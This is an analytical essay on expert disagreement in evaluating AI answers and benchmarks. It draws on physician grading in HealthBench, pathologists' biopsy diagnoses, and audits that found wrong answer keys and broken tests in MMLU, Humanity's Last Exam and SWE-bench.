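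Experts can disagree even about what an answer says. Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, tested their own company's search tool for scientific papers. Three biomedical experts read AI answers to 22 questions and decided whether each answer stated, contradicted or didn't address the claims that a good answer should contain. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.49 for the three labels and 0.53 when the last two were combined. The company had set minimum levels of 0.667 and 0.80 in advance, so it declined to call its model judge adequate, an unfavorable result that it had little reason to invent.

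These experts were again judging entailment, with a long answer as the premise, rather than whether the claims were true. One required claim was that stroke risk rises step by step with a patient's frailty. If an answer says only that the frailest patients had the most strokes, one expert may count the claim as stated and another may not. Some of the disagreement could also come from a lack of knowledge, because all three experts labelled questions from several medical fields. Alpha was 0.75 for sepsis but 0.20 for immunology, which had only 16 claims.

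### Agreement about what is right and what is wrong

High agreement on facts can hide disagreement about errors. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging human- and AI-written criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists independently judged each of 908 criticisms, which covered 27 of the papers.

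The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.28 because they accepted most of the criticisms. The published counts show that both accepted the same 743 criticisms, so they must both have rejected about 36 and split on about 129. When one rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only about a third of the time.

An evaluator who wants to know *which* criticisms are wrong should therefore get a second opinion on the rejected ones. The scientists may have disagreed partly because the instructions told them to reject a criticism if they had "any slight doubt" about it, and people differ in how easily they doubt.

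The scientists agreed less often, 59.9% of the time, on whether a correct criticism was significant, marginal or not significant. Part of that drop comes from having three options instead of two, and kappa was slightly higher than for correctness, at 0.31. They agreed 88.0% of the time on whether the reviewer had given enough evidence, with a kappa of 0.12. The raw percentages, but not the kappas, support the view that experts settle questions of fact more easily than questions of importance.

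Experts can also disagree about what they are able to check. In *HERA* (2026), two experts graded claims made by an AI agent that takes measurements on quantum devices. Where both gave a grade, they agreed on 78.4% of items about the agent's decisions but only 56.8% of items about what it had inferred from the data. One expert marked 51 items as unverifiable and the other marked 24, but only eight items were on both lists. The second expert had marked 32 of the first expert's 51 as correct. Agreement figures that leave out such items overstate how much the experts agreed.

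Experts seem to agree least on overall verdicts. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), reviewers judged AI answers on several criteria and then decided whether each was fit to publish. Their agreement was 0.83 on whether an answer had the right scope and 0.29 on whether to publish it, using a chance-corrected measure that is less distorted by skewed labels than kappa. Few answers had two reviewers, so the figures are only indicative, but the comparison is useful because the reviewers came from the same project.

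The results suggest that experts can usually agree on what kind of source an answer cites and whether a cited document supports a claim. They agree less reliably on whether individual facts are correct, though they do better when the evaluator specifies what evidence to use and how strict to be. They often disagree about how much a flaw matters or which of two good answers is better. This ranking is rough because the studies used different labels and subjects.

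Small disagreements about individual claims can also add up to a large disagreement about the whole answer. Wilde and colleagues extracted an average of 17 checkable claims from each answer by Claude Opus 4.7. Suppose all 17 claims in an answer are true, and two experts each wrongly reject 2% of true claims, independently. They disagree on only 4% of the claims, but each has a 29% chance of finding at least one supposed error, so they disagree 41% of the time about whether the answer is free of errors.

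Splitting the answer into claims lets the evaluator revisit the one or two disputed claims without rechecking the other 15. The evaluator still has to decide how to weight different faults, such as whether a missing fact is worse than a weak citation, but can make that decision once, publish it and apply it to every answer.

### Whether expert disagreement proves ambiguity

Lv and colleagues trained a model to write scoring criteria for each question. An AI judge using those criteria picked the experts' preferred report 65.7% of the time. Lv and colleagues treat the experts' own 71.4% agreement as a practical ceiling and attribute most of the remaining error to "genuinely ambiguous samples". The votes alone don't support this inference, though many researchers make it.

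Two different sets of reports would produce the same votes. In one, every pair contains a better report, and each expert independently picks it 83% of the time. In the other, 43% of pairs have an obvious winner that every expert picks, and each expert picks at random in the remaining 57%.

| | A better report in every pair | Obvious winners and toss-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 71% | 71% |
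| Three experts are unanimous | 57% | 57% |
| Ten experts would be unanimous | 15% | 43% |
| Best possible score against the majority of three | 92% | 71% |

Two explanations fit the published figures almost exactly. Either some pairs are toss-ups, or every pair has a better report and the experts' disagreements are mistakes. The model is close to the best possible score under the first explanation, but 26 percentage points short of it under the second. Three votes per pair can't distinguish between them, but ten votes on a sample of pairs could.

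Even when nothing is ambiguous, experts may disagree, and one reason is that the answers are nearly equal in quality. Hwang and colleagues found that two experts agreed on 73.1% of comparisons between the highest- and lowest-ranked systems, but only 55.3% of those between the top two. Lv and colleagues deliberately kept only the two best reports for each question, so the reports they compared were close in quality. Two clear and accurate reports can be so similar in quality that choosing between them is almost arbitrary. The choice then matters less, since either report would serve the user about equally well.

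Experts can also disagree because the criteria are unstated. Hwang and colleagues told their experts to rank reports by their own preference. One expert's rankings most closely followed that expert's own scores for relevance and completeness, while another's gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims. If the evaluator had specified the weights, some of these disagreements would probably have disappeared, just as the engineer and the adviser would agree about the heat pump reports if they used the same weights.

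People may also be judging different things without realising it. In the near- and deep-expert settings, each expert chose which claims to check, and the model judge chose its own. Hwang and colleagues then gave 15 other researchers 80 claims that the model had already checked. The researchers agreed with the model 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support and 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim, compared with 50% to 63% before. Different people took part and the measure was slightly different, so matching the claims can't explain the whole improvement, but it probably explains some of it.

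Fatigue is harder to assess because none of these studies measured it, but the workload could have caused it. At 45 to 50 minutes a ranking, Hwang and colleagues' main task would have taken about 300 hours, or 60 hours per expert. Xu and colleagues paid $3.25 for a question that took 15 to 30 minutes, or $6.50 to $13 an hour, which gives a freelancer a reason to hurry. Having experts judge some of the same pairs again on another day would show how often they disagree with themselves.

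Experts make mistakes even when they are motivated and know the subject. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI research reports on questions from their own fields. The researchers included 143 hidden test claims with known answers and planted errors in 120 of them. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and that their full payment depended on passing them. They judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, while calling every one unsupported would have scored 84%.

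If two such specialists worked independently and every claim were equally hard, they would agree only 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. An evaluator who saw only their votes might conclude that the claims were ambiguous, even though each had a known answer. Real claims vary in difficulty, which would raise agreement somewhat, but an evaluator could still make this mistake.

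The specialists then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three increasingly capable AI checkers and decided in each dispute whether to change the label. Accuracy rose to 90.9%. In the published breakdown, specialists who started with the right answer kept it more than four times in five when the AI verdict was wrong, so they weren't simply deferring to the AI. Planted errors may be easier to confirm than the mistakes AI systems make on their own, so the gain could be smaller in ordinary use. Still, most of the specialists' initial mistakes came from epistemic uncertainty, which better evidence removed. A second specialist working alone under the same conditions would probably have made many of the same kinds of mistake.

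## Physicians grading AI answers: missing information versus medical ambiguity

A doctor grading a chatbot's answer may lack information that medical training can't supply, such as the age of the person who asked. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, lets researchers compare how much doctors disagree when such information is missing with how much they disagree when medicine hasn't settled the question.

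Each conversation ends with a user's message, and an AI model writes the next reply. Physicians wrote criteria for judging the replies, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a reply gains 7 points if it states that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

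To measure how much physicians agree, OpenAI had them grade replies too. The physician reads the conversation, one reply and one criterion, and marks the criterion "met" or "not met". In an example from *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a user reports that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding and has falling blood pressure. One criterion requires the reply to begin by telling the user to call for help. The reply recommends fluids and more clotting factor but never mentions calling anyone, so the grade is "not met".

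### Where the variation in grades comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these grades, which 186 physicians gave to 29,511 cases. Each case combines a conversation, a reply and one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They chose "met" 77% of the time, and two physicians choosing at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. That gives a kappa of a little under 0.4.

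Agnoli and colleagues rechecked 3,000 of the grades and found that GPT-4.1, HealthBench's automatic grader, matched physicians about as closely as physicians matched one another. This result is weak evidence about disputed cases, because when two physicians give opposite grades, any grade the model gives will match one of them.

Borgohain and Mariathas then found that differences between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, while differences between criteria account for 15.8%. They estimate that a physician one standard deviation more lenient than average would mark about 82% of cases as met, compared with an average of 76%, and that a criterion one standard deviation easier than average would be met about 93% of the time.

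The remaining 81.8% varies from case to case. Borgohain and Mariathas treat it as noise in the physicians' judgment, but part of it must come from real differences between replies. If one reply mentions calling for help and another doesn't, two physicians who grade both correctly will add to the variation without disagreeing.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the variance in grades lies within cases. With only two possible grades, the variance within a case is half the chance that two physicians disagree. That is about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18.

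| Source of variation in the grades | Share |
|---|---|
| Some physicians are more lenient than others | 2.4% |
| Some criteria are easier to meet than others | 15.8% |
| Some replies do better on the same criterion, and physicians agree that they do | about 23% |
| Physicians disagree about a particular case, beyond their general leniency | about 58% |

Disagreement about particular cases is still the largest part. Replacing a few unusual physicians wouldn't reduce it much. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the share of disputed cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Rewriting a few bad criteria wouldn't reduce it much either, because the criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in *whether* physicians disagree.

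They also found that physicians disagreed no less on cases in their own specialty, but this is weak evidence against sending heart questions to cardiologists. The data didn't include the physicians' specialties, so Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each one from the kind of case the physician graded most, which on average made up only 42% of that physician's cases. The study could easily have missed a real advantage for specialists.

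### Missing details and unsettled medicine

In a separate exercise, physicians sorted 8,526 cases from 711 conversations by the kind of uncertainty in the user's question. The project called the uncertainty reducible if the question lacked context or used ambiguous phrasing, and irreducible if it involved only genuine medical ambiguity. The remaining questions involved no uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the user's question | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement, compared with no uncertainty |
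|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25) |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06) |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the question left out information. They disagreed no more often on questions where medicine had no firm answer than on questions without any uncertainty. The interval around the 1.01 estimate for medical ambiguity is compatible with a disagreement rate from about 11% to 16%, so ambiguity may have a small effect, but not one as large as that of missing information.

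A second set of tags gives a similar result. Among 3,230 cases, physicians disagreed on 35.3% of those where the question didn't give enough context and 25.8% of those where it did.

Whether uncertainty counts as reducible depends on what someone is allowed to do to resolve it. *ClinAlign* (2026), which sorts health questions for training AI models, calls uncertainty reducible if follow-up questions in the conversation could supply the missing details, and irreducible if resolving it takes an examination or a test. Under that definition, uncertainty about the ibuprofen user's kidney function is reducible if the user has a recent test result and irreducible if not. HealthBench's irreducible category, as Borgohain and Mariathas describe it, covers uncertainty that comes from the limits of medical knowledge, which a blood test might not reduce.

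### Agreeing that the answer is uncertain

Genuine medical ambiguity doesn't divide the physicians, probably because they were grading a reply to the medical question rather than answering it themselves. Doctors who don't know the answer can still agree on what a good reply should say.

Specialists can be uncertain about a medical claim and still agree on how to grade a reply about it. For example, they might put the chance that a daily glass of wine protects the heart anywhere from 20% to 60%. But if the criterion is that the reply should describe the evidence as uncertain, they can all mark a reply that does so as "met" and one that says wine protects the heart as "not met".

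HealthBench contains many criteria of this kind. In another example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a user demands a final answer on the cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information. One criterion awards 5 points for suitable hedging, and the reply meets it by declining to name a cause. Without more information, the chatbot can't reduce its uncertainty, but a physician can still grade the reply easily.

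When a question leaves out details about the user, physicians who agree on everything about ibuprofen may still grade the same reply differently because they imagine different users. They may also disagree about whether the chatbot should have asked about the user's kidneys before giving any advice.

The disagreement rates for HealthBench's seven task types fit this explanation. Physicians disagreed most (30.0%) on tasks that test whether the chatbot asks for missing context, and least (19.2%) on those that test whether it expresses the right amount of doubt.

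The result would probably be different if the graders had to answer a medical question yes or no. The same specialists might well disagree about whether a particular patient should drink a daily glass of wine. The odds ratio of 1.01 therefore applies to grading replies and can't be assumed to hold for treatment decisions.

The tags may also understate the effect of ambiguity, because the tagging process required physicians to agree on how uncertain a question was. If physicians were evenly split over whether the evidence on wine was settled, the question would be less likely to receive a tag, even though they would also grade replies to it differently.

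### Adding information instead of expertise

If two doctors disagree because the question leaves out details about the patient, a more senior doctor won't settle it, because even a kidney specialist can't tell from the question whether the patient has kidney disease. The evaluator would do better to add a sentence about the patient and ask the same two doctors again.

Some HealthBench conversations leave details out on purpose to see whether the chatbot asks for them, so adding those details would ruin the test. The evaluator can instead make the criterion more precise, for example by stating that a reply must ask about kidney disease before it recommends a dose.

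Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The figure is correct but understates the potential gain. It is low mainly because nobody can predict from a tag whether two physicians will disagree on a given case. If the questions with missing details had produced disputes at the same rate as the others, the total would have fallen by about 500 from roughly 1,640, or nearly a third.

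That calculation assumes that the missing details caused the extra disputes, which the study can't establish because nobody added the details and had the physicians grade again. The analysis also reports no control for the criterion, and different kinds of question call for different criteria. For example, whether a reply "asks for the relevant details" applies mainly to questions that lack them, and it may be harder to judge than whether a reply is accurate. Across the whole dataset, the criterion explains about as much of the variation in disagreement as the tags do in the data they cover, so differences between criteria could in principle produce the entire effect. Comparing grades on the same criterion with and without missing details would help to separate the effect of the missing details from that of the criterion.

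Experiments that added context have had weaker results. Malaviya and colleagues' raters, who were not doctors, agreed only slightly more when they saw invented details about the user. Chen and Zhang found that context could even make people less sure. Missing information probably causes some disagreement among physicians, but an evaluator should test whether adding context helps on a small batch before relying on it.

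### What else divides physicians

Physicians disagreed on about 13% of the cases even when the question contained no uncertainty. One reason may be that replies often hint at something without stating it. In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two separate groups of Chinese physicians applied the same criteria to the same AI answers, making 82,500 pairs of decisions. Where agreement was low, the answers were often broadly plausible but left key points implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a drug. A stricter criterion would settle whether a hint is enough, but more expertise or more facts about the patient would not.

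Physicians agree more when the question is short and has a known answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) took questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Ten physicians independently judged five AI answers to each of 200 questions, with the flashcard's answer for reference. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time, with a mean kappa of 0.61.

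These physicians could also abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. HealthBench physicians had to choose "met" or "not met", so some of their disagreements may have arisen because a doctor didn't know the subject. An option to abstain would help an evaluator find which cases to send to a different specialist.

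Philipp and colleagues had two physicians grade each of a further 3,600 questions and called in a tenth physician when the first two left an answer without a majority. The extra vote produced a majority for 91.6% of those answers. A high rate follows almost automatically from the procedure, because with only two labels, a third vote always breaks a one-to-one tie unless the third physician abstains. The result is therefore weak evidence that most expert disagreement can be resolved.

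Studies that compare each physician with a consensus tend to report higher agreement than studies that compare physicians with one another. In Philipp and colleagues' data, kappa rises from 0.61 to 0.71 when each physician is compared with the majority of the other nine. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a mean kappa of 0.81 for three physicians, but it compared each one with a reference built from the other two, with a fourth physician settling their disputes. Even so, the individual kappas fell to between 0.48 and 0.69 on whether an AI answer had *applied* its evidence properly.

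### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Some disagreement isn't caused by anything in the case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors call unwanted variation between judgments "noise" and divide it into several kinds. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) applies these categories to medicine.

- **Level noise** is the difference between judges' averages. One physician marks more replies as "met" than another across the board.
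- **Stable pattern noise** is a judge's lasting reaction to a particular kind of case. Dlugos and colleagues describe a doctor who once missed a serious diagnosis in a farmer and now sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries.
- **Occasion noise** comes from passing circumstances. The same doctor, running late at the end of a clinic, tells the next man with chest pain that he has strained a muscle.

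Pattern noise combines the second and third kinds. Level noise corresponds to the physician's 2.4% share in HealthBench, so it is small. An evaluator could correct for it by adjusting each physician's grades for their average, but would gain little.

The other two kinds, occasion noise and stable pattern noise, are harder to separate because no HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, and this makes it harder to choose a remedy. Averaging several grades reduces occasion noise, even if they all come from one doctor on different days. Stable pattern noise remains when the same doctor grades again, and some of it, like the psychiatrists' different clinical priorities, may be worth keeping.

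Occasion noise can be large in medicine. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons gave their opinions on 19 test cases and later judged the same cases again. In 12 of the 19, at least a fifth of the opinions reversed. If two surgeons disagree on such a case, the reason might only be that they judged it on different days.

HealthBench has two graders for 94.1% of its cases, too few to tell whether they disagree because one physician was tired, one knew more, or the profession is evenly divided.

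### Pathologists and breast biopsies

Specialists also disagree when they diagnose patients themselves. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared 6,900 diagnoses by 115 US pathologists, who each examined 60 breast biopsies, with those of a panel of three leading specialists. The panel members had judged every biopsy alone, then discussed the ones they disagreed on.

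| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists who gave the same diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% |
| Benign, without atypia | 87% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it) | 48% |
| All biopsies | 75.3% |

The overall figure would be higher in ordinary practice, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately made atypia 30% of their sample, while it accounts for only 4% to 10% of biopsies.

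Atypia lies in the middle of a continuous range from healthy tissue to cancer. In cases the panel diagnosed as atypia, 35% of the pathologists' diagnoses were milder than the panel's and 17% were more serious. The panel members' own first, independent diagnoses matched their final verdict in only 80% of these cases.

The comparison with HealthBench shows how much the form of the question matters. Two physicians who are unsure about wine can both approve a reply that admits the uncertainty, but two pathologists who think a biopsy is on the border of atypia have to choose a category. If they choose different ones, their answers count as a disagreement even though they share the same doubt. The pathologists often knew when they were having difficulty. They matched the panel 82% of the time when they didn't want a second opinion and 63% when they did.

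Pathologists who saw at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw fewer than five. But Elmore and colleagues note that there is no evidence the panel's diagnoses better predict what happens to patients. The more experienced pathologists may be right more often, or they may only share the panel's conventions.

More information might have resolved some of the disagreement. Each pathologist saw one slide per patient, but in practice they usually have several and can order further stains. Occasion noise probably also played a part. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a later experiment in which pathologists reexamined the same biopsies and repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only 53% of the time. If pathologists change their own diagnoses this often, much of the disagreement between them can't come from differences in training.

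Elmore and colleagues gave the pathologists no shared definitions, so unclear rules may also have caused some of the disagreement. *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* offers some evidence on this. Nine breast pathologists from the Netherlands, the UK and the US graded samples from 425 women as low, intermediate or high grade, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.50. Adjusting for their different national guidelines raised it only to 0.53. Among the pathologists who used the UK guidelines, it was 0.58, which is significantly higher but still far from full agreement.

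## Expert audits that separate wrong answers from ambiguous questions

The physicians and pathologists had no answer key to be checked against, but most tests of AI models have one. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a key, and a model's score is the share of its answers that match the key. When a strong model's answer differs from the key, the model may be wrong, the key may be wrong, or the question may allow both answers. Researchers audit the benchmark to find out which.

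Checking every question is often impractical, so many auditors pick suspicious ones, such as those on which strong models contradict the key. Experts then work out the answer and, if it differs from the key, look for the cause. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple procedure for MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The annotator first decides whether the question and its options are clear. If they are, the annotator counts the correct options and, if there is exactly one, checks that the key names it.

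### One question of each kind

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found a clear error in the answer key for a set of school arithmetic problems. In one problem, someone has 86 candies and 28 cookies, with the cookies divided equally among 14 bags, and the question is how many bags of cookies there are. The correct answer is 14, but the key gives 2, which is the number of cookies in each bag.

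Another of their examples is an ambiguous question. Ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer shares 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". How many cows are in eight of the stalls? With ten stalls the answer is 192, and with twenty stalls of 20 cows it is 176. A professor of mathematics can't choose between them, because only the person who wrote the question knows which number was a mistake.

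Gema and colleagues describe a logic question with more than one right answer. The answer key accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C and rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, but both mean that F and L are true and C is false.

Sometimes the question is sound and the models are wrong. In one question that Vendrow and colleagues kept, somebody stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". In the answer key, "it" is the coffee, but most of the models they tested in January 2025 chose the pen.

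| Finding | Usual remedy | What an expert adds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | Correct the key | The right answer |
| Unclear question | Rewrite or drop the question | Confirmation that more than one reading is possible |
| Several right answers | Accept all of them | The answers that the key leaves out |
| Sound question | Keep it | Confirmation that the model made the mistake |

### Audits of older benchmarks

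Fourteen annotators, whom Gema and colleagues call human experts, checked 100 random questions from each MMLU subject and looked up the original source where they could find it. More than 9% of the 5,700 questions had a fault. Weighting the subjects by size gives an estimate of 6.49% for the whole benchmark, or about 900 questions.

Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions. About a third of the questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, and about one in seven was unclear. Many of the wrongly marked questions were easy, so Gema and colleagues suspect that somebody copied the answers incorrectly from a textbook. When they removed the faulty questions, Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 57% to 93%, and the model moved from 16th place to first.

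The annotators didn't always agree about which questions were faulty. Gema and colleagues compared three annotators' verdicts in five subjects. Cohen's kappa was a perfect 1.0 for formal logic and 0.95 for college chemistry, but only 0.67 for virology and 0.64 for human sexuality. At virology's error rate of 57%, a kappa of 0.67 means that two annotators disagreed about roughly one question in six. Other annotators would therefore have found a somewhat different error rate.

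Some questions also lacked a detail that the intended reader would have supplied. The law questions don't specify that American law applies, an omission that a French lawyer would notice but an American law student might not. Two reputable sources gave conflicting answers to a question about perceived corruption in Ethiopia.

Vendrow and colleagues re-examined samples from 15 older benchmarks, most of them at school level, to produce "platinum" versions on which a perfect score is possible. They inspected every question that at least one of several models got wrong. In the 14 benchmarks without pictures, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions as poorly written and corrected only 26 answer keys. More than 60% of the removed questions came from three reading tests, often because a question had too many acceptable answers to list. A few of the removed questions made no sense, such as "What isn't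 the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

Bad questions outnumbered wrong answer keys by about 12 to 1 in these benchmarks, but in virology wrong keys were more common than unclear questions. A subject expert would have been much more useful for virology.

Rein and colleagues tried to catch such problems before publication. For *GPQA* (2024), a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, they asked specialists who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field to answer each other's questions. The specialists matched the answer key 65% of the time. Highly skilled people from other fields matched it 34% of the time, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. Random guessing among the four options would match it 25% of the time.

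This is strong evidence that expertise can settle questions that a clever outsider with a search engine can't. But the specialists missed 35% of the answers. If we discount the clear mistakes they recognised afterwards, their score rises to 74%. The remaining quarter could come from wrong answer keys, unclear questions or mistakes nobody recognised, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

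### Rival audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The best example of auditors reaching different error rates is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which Phan, Gatti and colleagues designed to be too hard for the models of the time (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* how they built it. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, competed for $500,000 in prizes. The organisers rejected any question that leading models could answer. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts got through, and reviewers with graduate degrees helped reduce these to 2,500 public questions.

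This filter is more likely to pass questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers one correctly will appear to fail. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and no model ever matched one, all 2,100 would pass the filter and make up 16% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. It was up to these experts to find the wrong keys, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

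The organisers also paid the public to report errors. They removed the confirmed errors and finalised the 2,500 questions in April 2025, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page. In July, the research company FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. It had used human experts and its own AI tools to check the answers, and it released a smaller set of questions that had passed.

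Phan and colleagues then ran their own check on biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated expert disagreement at about 18%. They said it would rise to 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question. The questions and reviewers were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the counting rule.

One of FutureHouse's examples shows that the rule for what counts as an error can matter just as much. The question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer is oganesson. Chemists have made only a handful of atoms of it. It is in the same column of the periodic table as helium and neon, but theory predicts that it is a solid, and published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. An auditor who goes by the column can defend the answer, one who expects a noble gas to be a gas will call it wrong,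 and a third could reasonably fault the question instead.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts, mostly with master's degrees or PhDs, checked each question, its answer key and its worked solution. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times. Internal reviewers kept 668 questions unchanged. For those that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and the internal reviewers chose one or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained "uncertain".

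Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so they don't amount to an error rate of 46%. The published scores allow a better estimate, based on the share of text questions whose wording or key changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.04 percentage points on those questions and by 9.95 points on all the text questions. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

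| Audit | What counted against a question | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Published research conflicts with the answer | 29% (chemistry and biology) |
| Phan and colleagues | Expert disagreement, but one dissenter isn't enough | 18% (biology, chemistry and health) |
| Phan and colleagues | One dissenting expert | 25% (same questions) |
| Zhai and colleagues | The auditors changed the question or the key | About 26% (all subjects) |

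The similar figures in the table are partly a coincidence, because the audits covered different subjects. The 26% includes notation errors that might not have misled a reader, and it excludes the uncertain questions.

Even when experts confidently correct an answer, they may have had to choose between calling it wrong and calling the question ambiguous. One HLE question is about a way of speeding up language models, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The task is to give the share of the draft that should be accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 1, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two jobs. Zhai and colleagues classed this as an error and changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the formula for the chance of acceptance, min(1, p/p). An engineer could reply that the original answer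 was true of real hardware, and that the question should have specified theory or practice.

The 689 uncertain questions aren't all ambiguous either. Zhai and colleagues put a question in this group if their experts couldn't agree or if it needed knowledge the team didn't have. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. The other categories make up about 22% of HLE, or 550 questions, including one that asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. If no auditor reads Palmyrene, such a question stays uncertain even if it is clear to someone who does. Zhai and colleagues therefore tag each uncertain question with the kind of specialist it needs, which is more useful than calling the whole group ambiguous.

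### Tests that reject working code

In programming benchmarks, the answer key is a set of automated tests. SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. These tests can be wrong in the same ways as a written answer key.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems in the benchmark that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI had created the benchmark in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, then keeping 500. In the later audit, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

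In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict. In one, they required a new function named `get_annotation`, but the problem report never mentioned that name, so a working repair that used another name would fail. Such a problem is like a question with several right answers. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features nobody had asked for. One report described a single bug, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

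The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, and all 82 had passed a review by three experts. OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI has since withdrawn that recommendation as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automatic filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks from the 731 in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. AI agents investigated each of the 286 several times and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the same 286 tasks and sent disagreements or doubtful cases for further review, which gave 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

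Part of the gap is probably due to the different information each group used. The agents could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often shows what a vague request must mean. The engineers formed their first opinion from the request, the tests and the reference repair. A request can be ambiguous to somebody who sees only those and clear to somebody who has studied the project. The engineers also more often judged the main fault to be tests that let incomplete repairs pass (9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents).

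### When the model corrects the experts

Models used to be little help to auditors. When Gema and colleagues used 2024 models to find faults in MMLU, even the best combination of model and method did poorly. By late 2026, if a model's answer differed from the answer key, that was a good reason to suspect the key was wrong.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists in each area. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day, and experts in neighbouring fields much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3.

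Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists who had written the problems, the specialists found and corrected subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every such case. These were label errors in the strictest sense, because the people who had supplied the answers withdrew them.

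In the same audit, an automatic check found that two problems were ambiguous because they didn't fully specify their conventions, so Chandra and colleagues accepted the answers that followed from each convention the models had used. The one problem that Astra never solved, which no other model solved either, asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. Its solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

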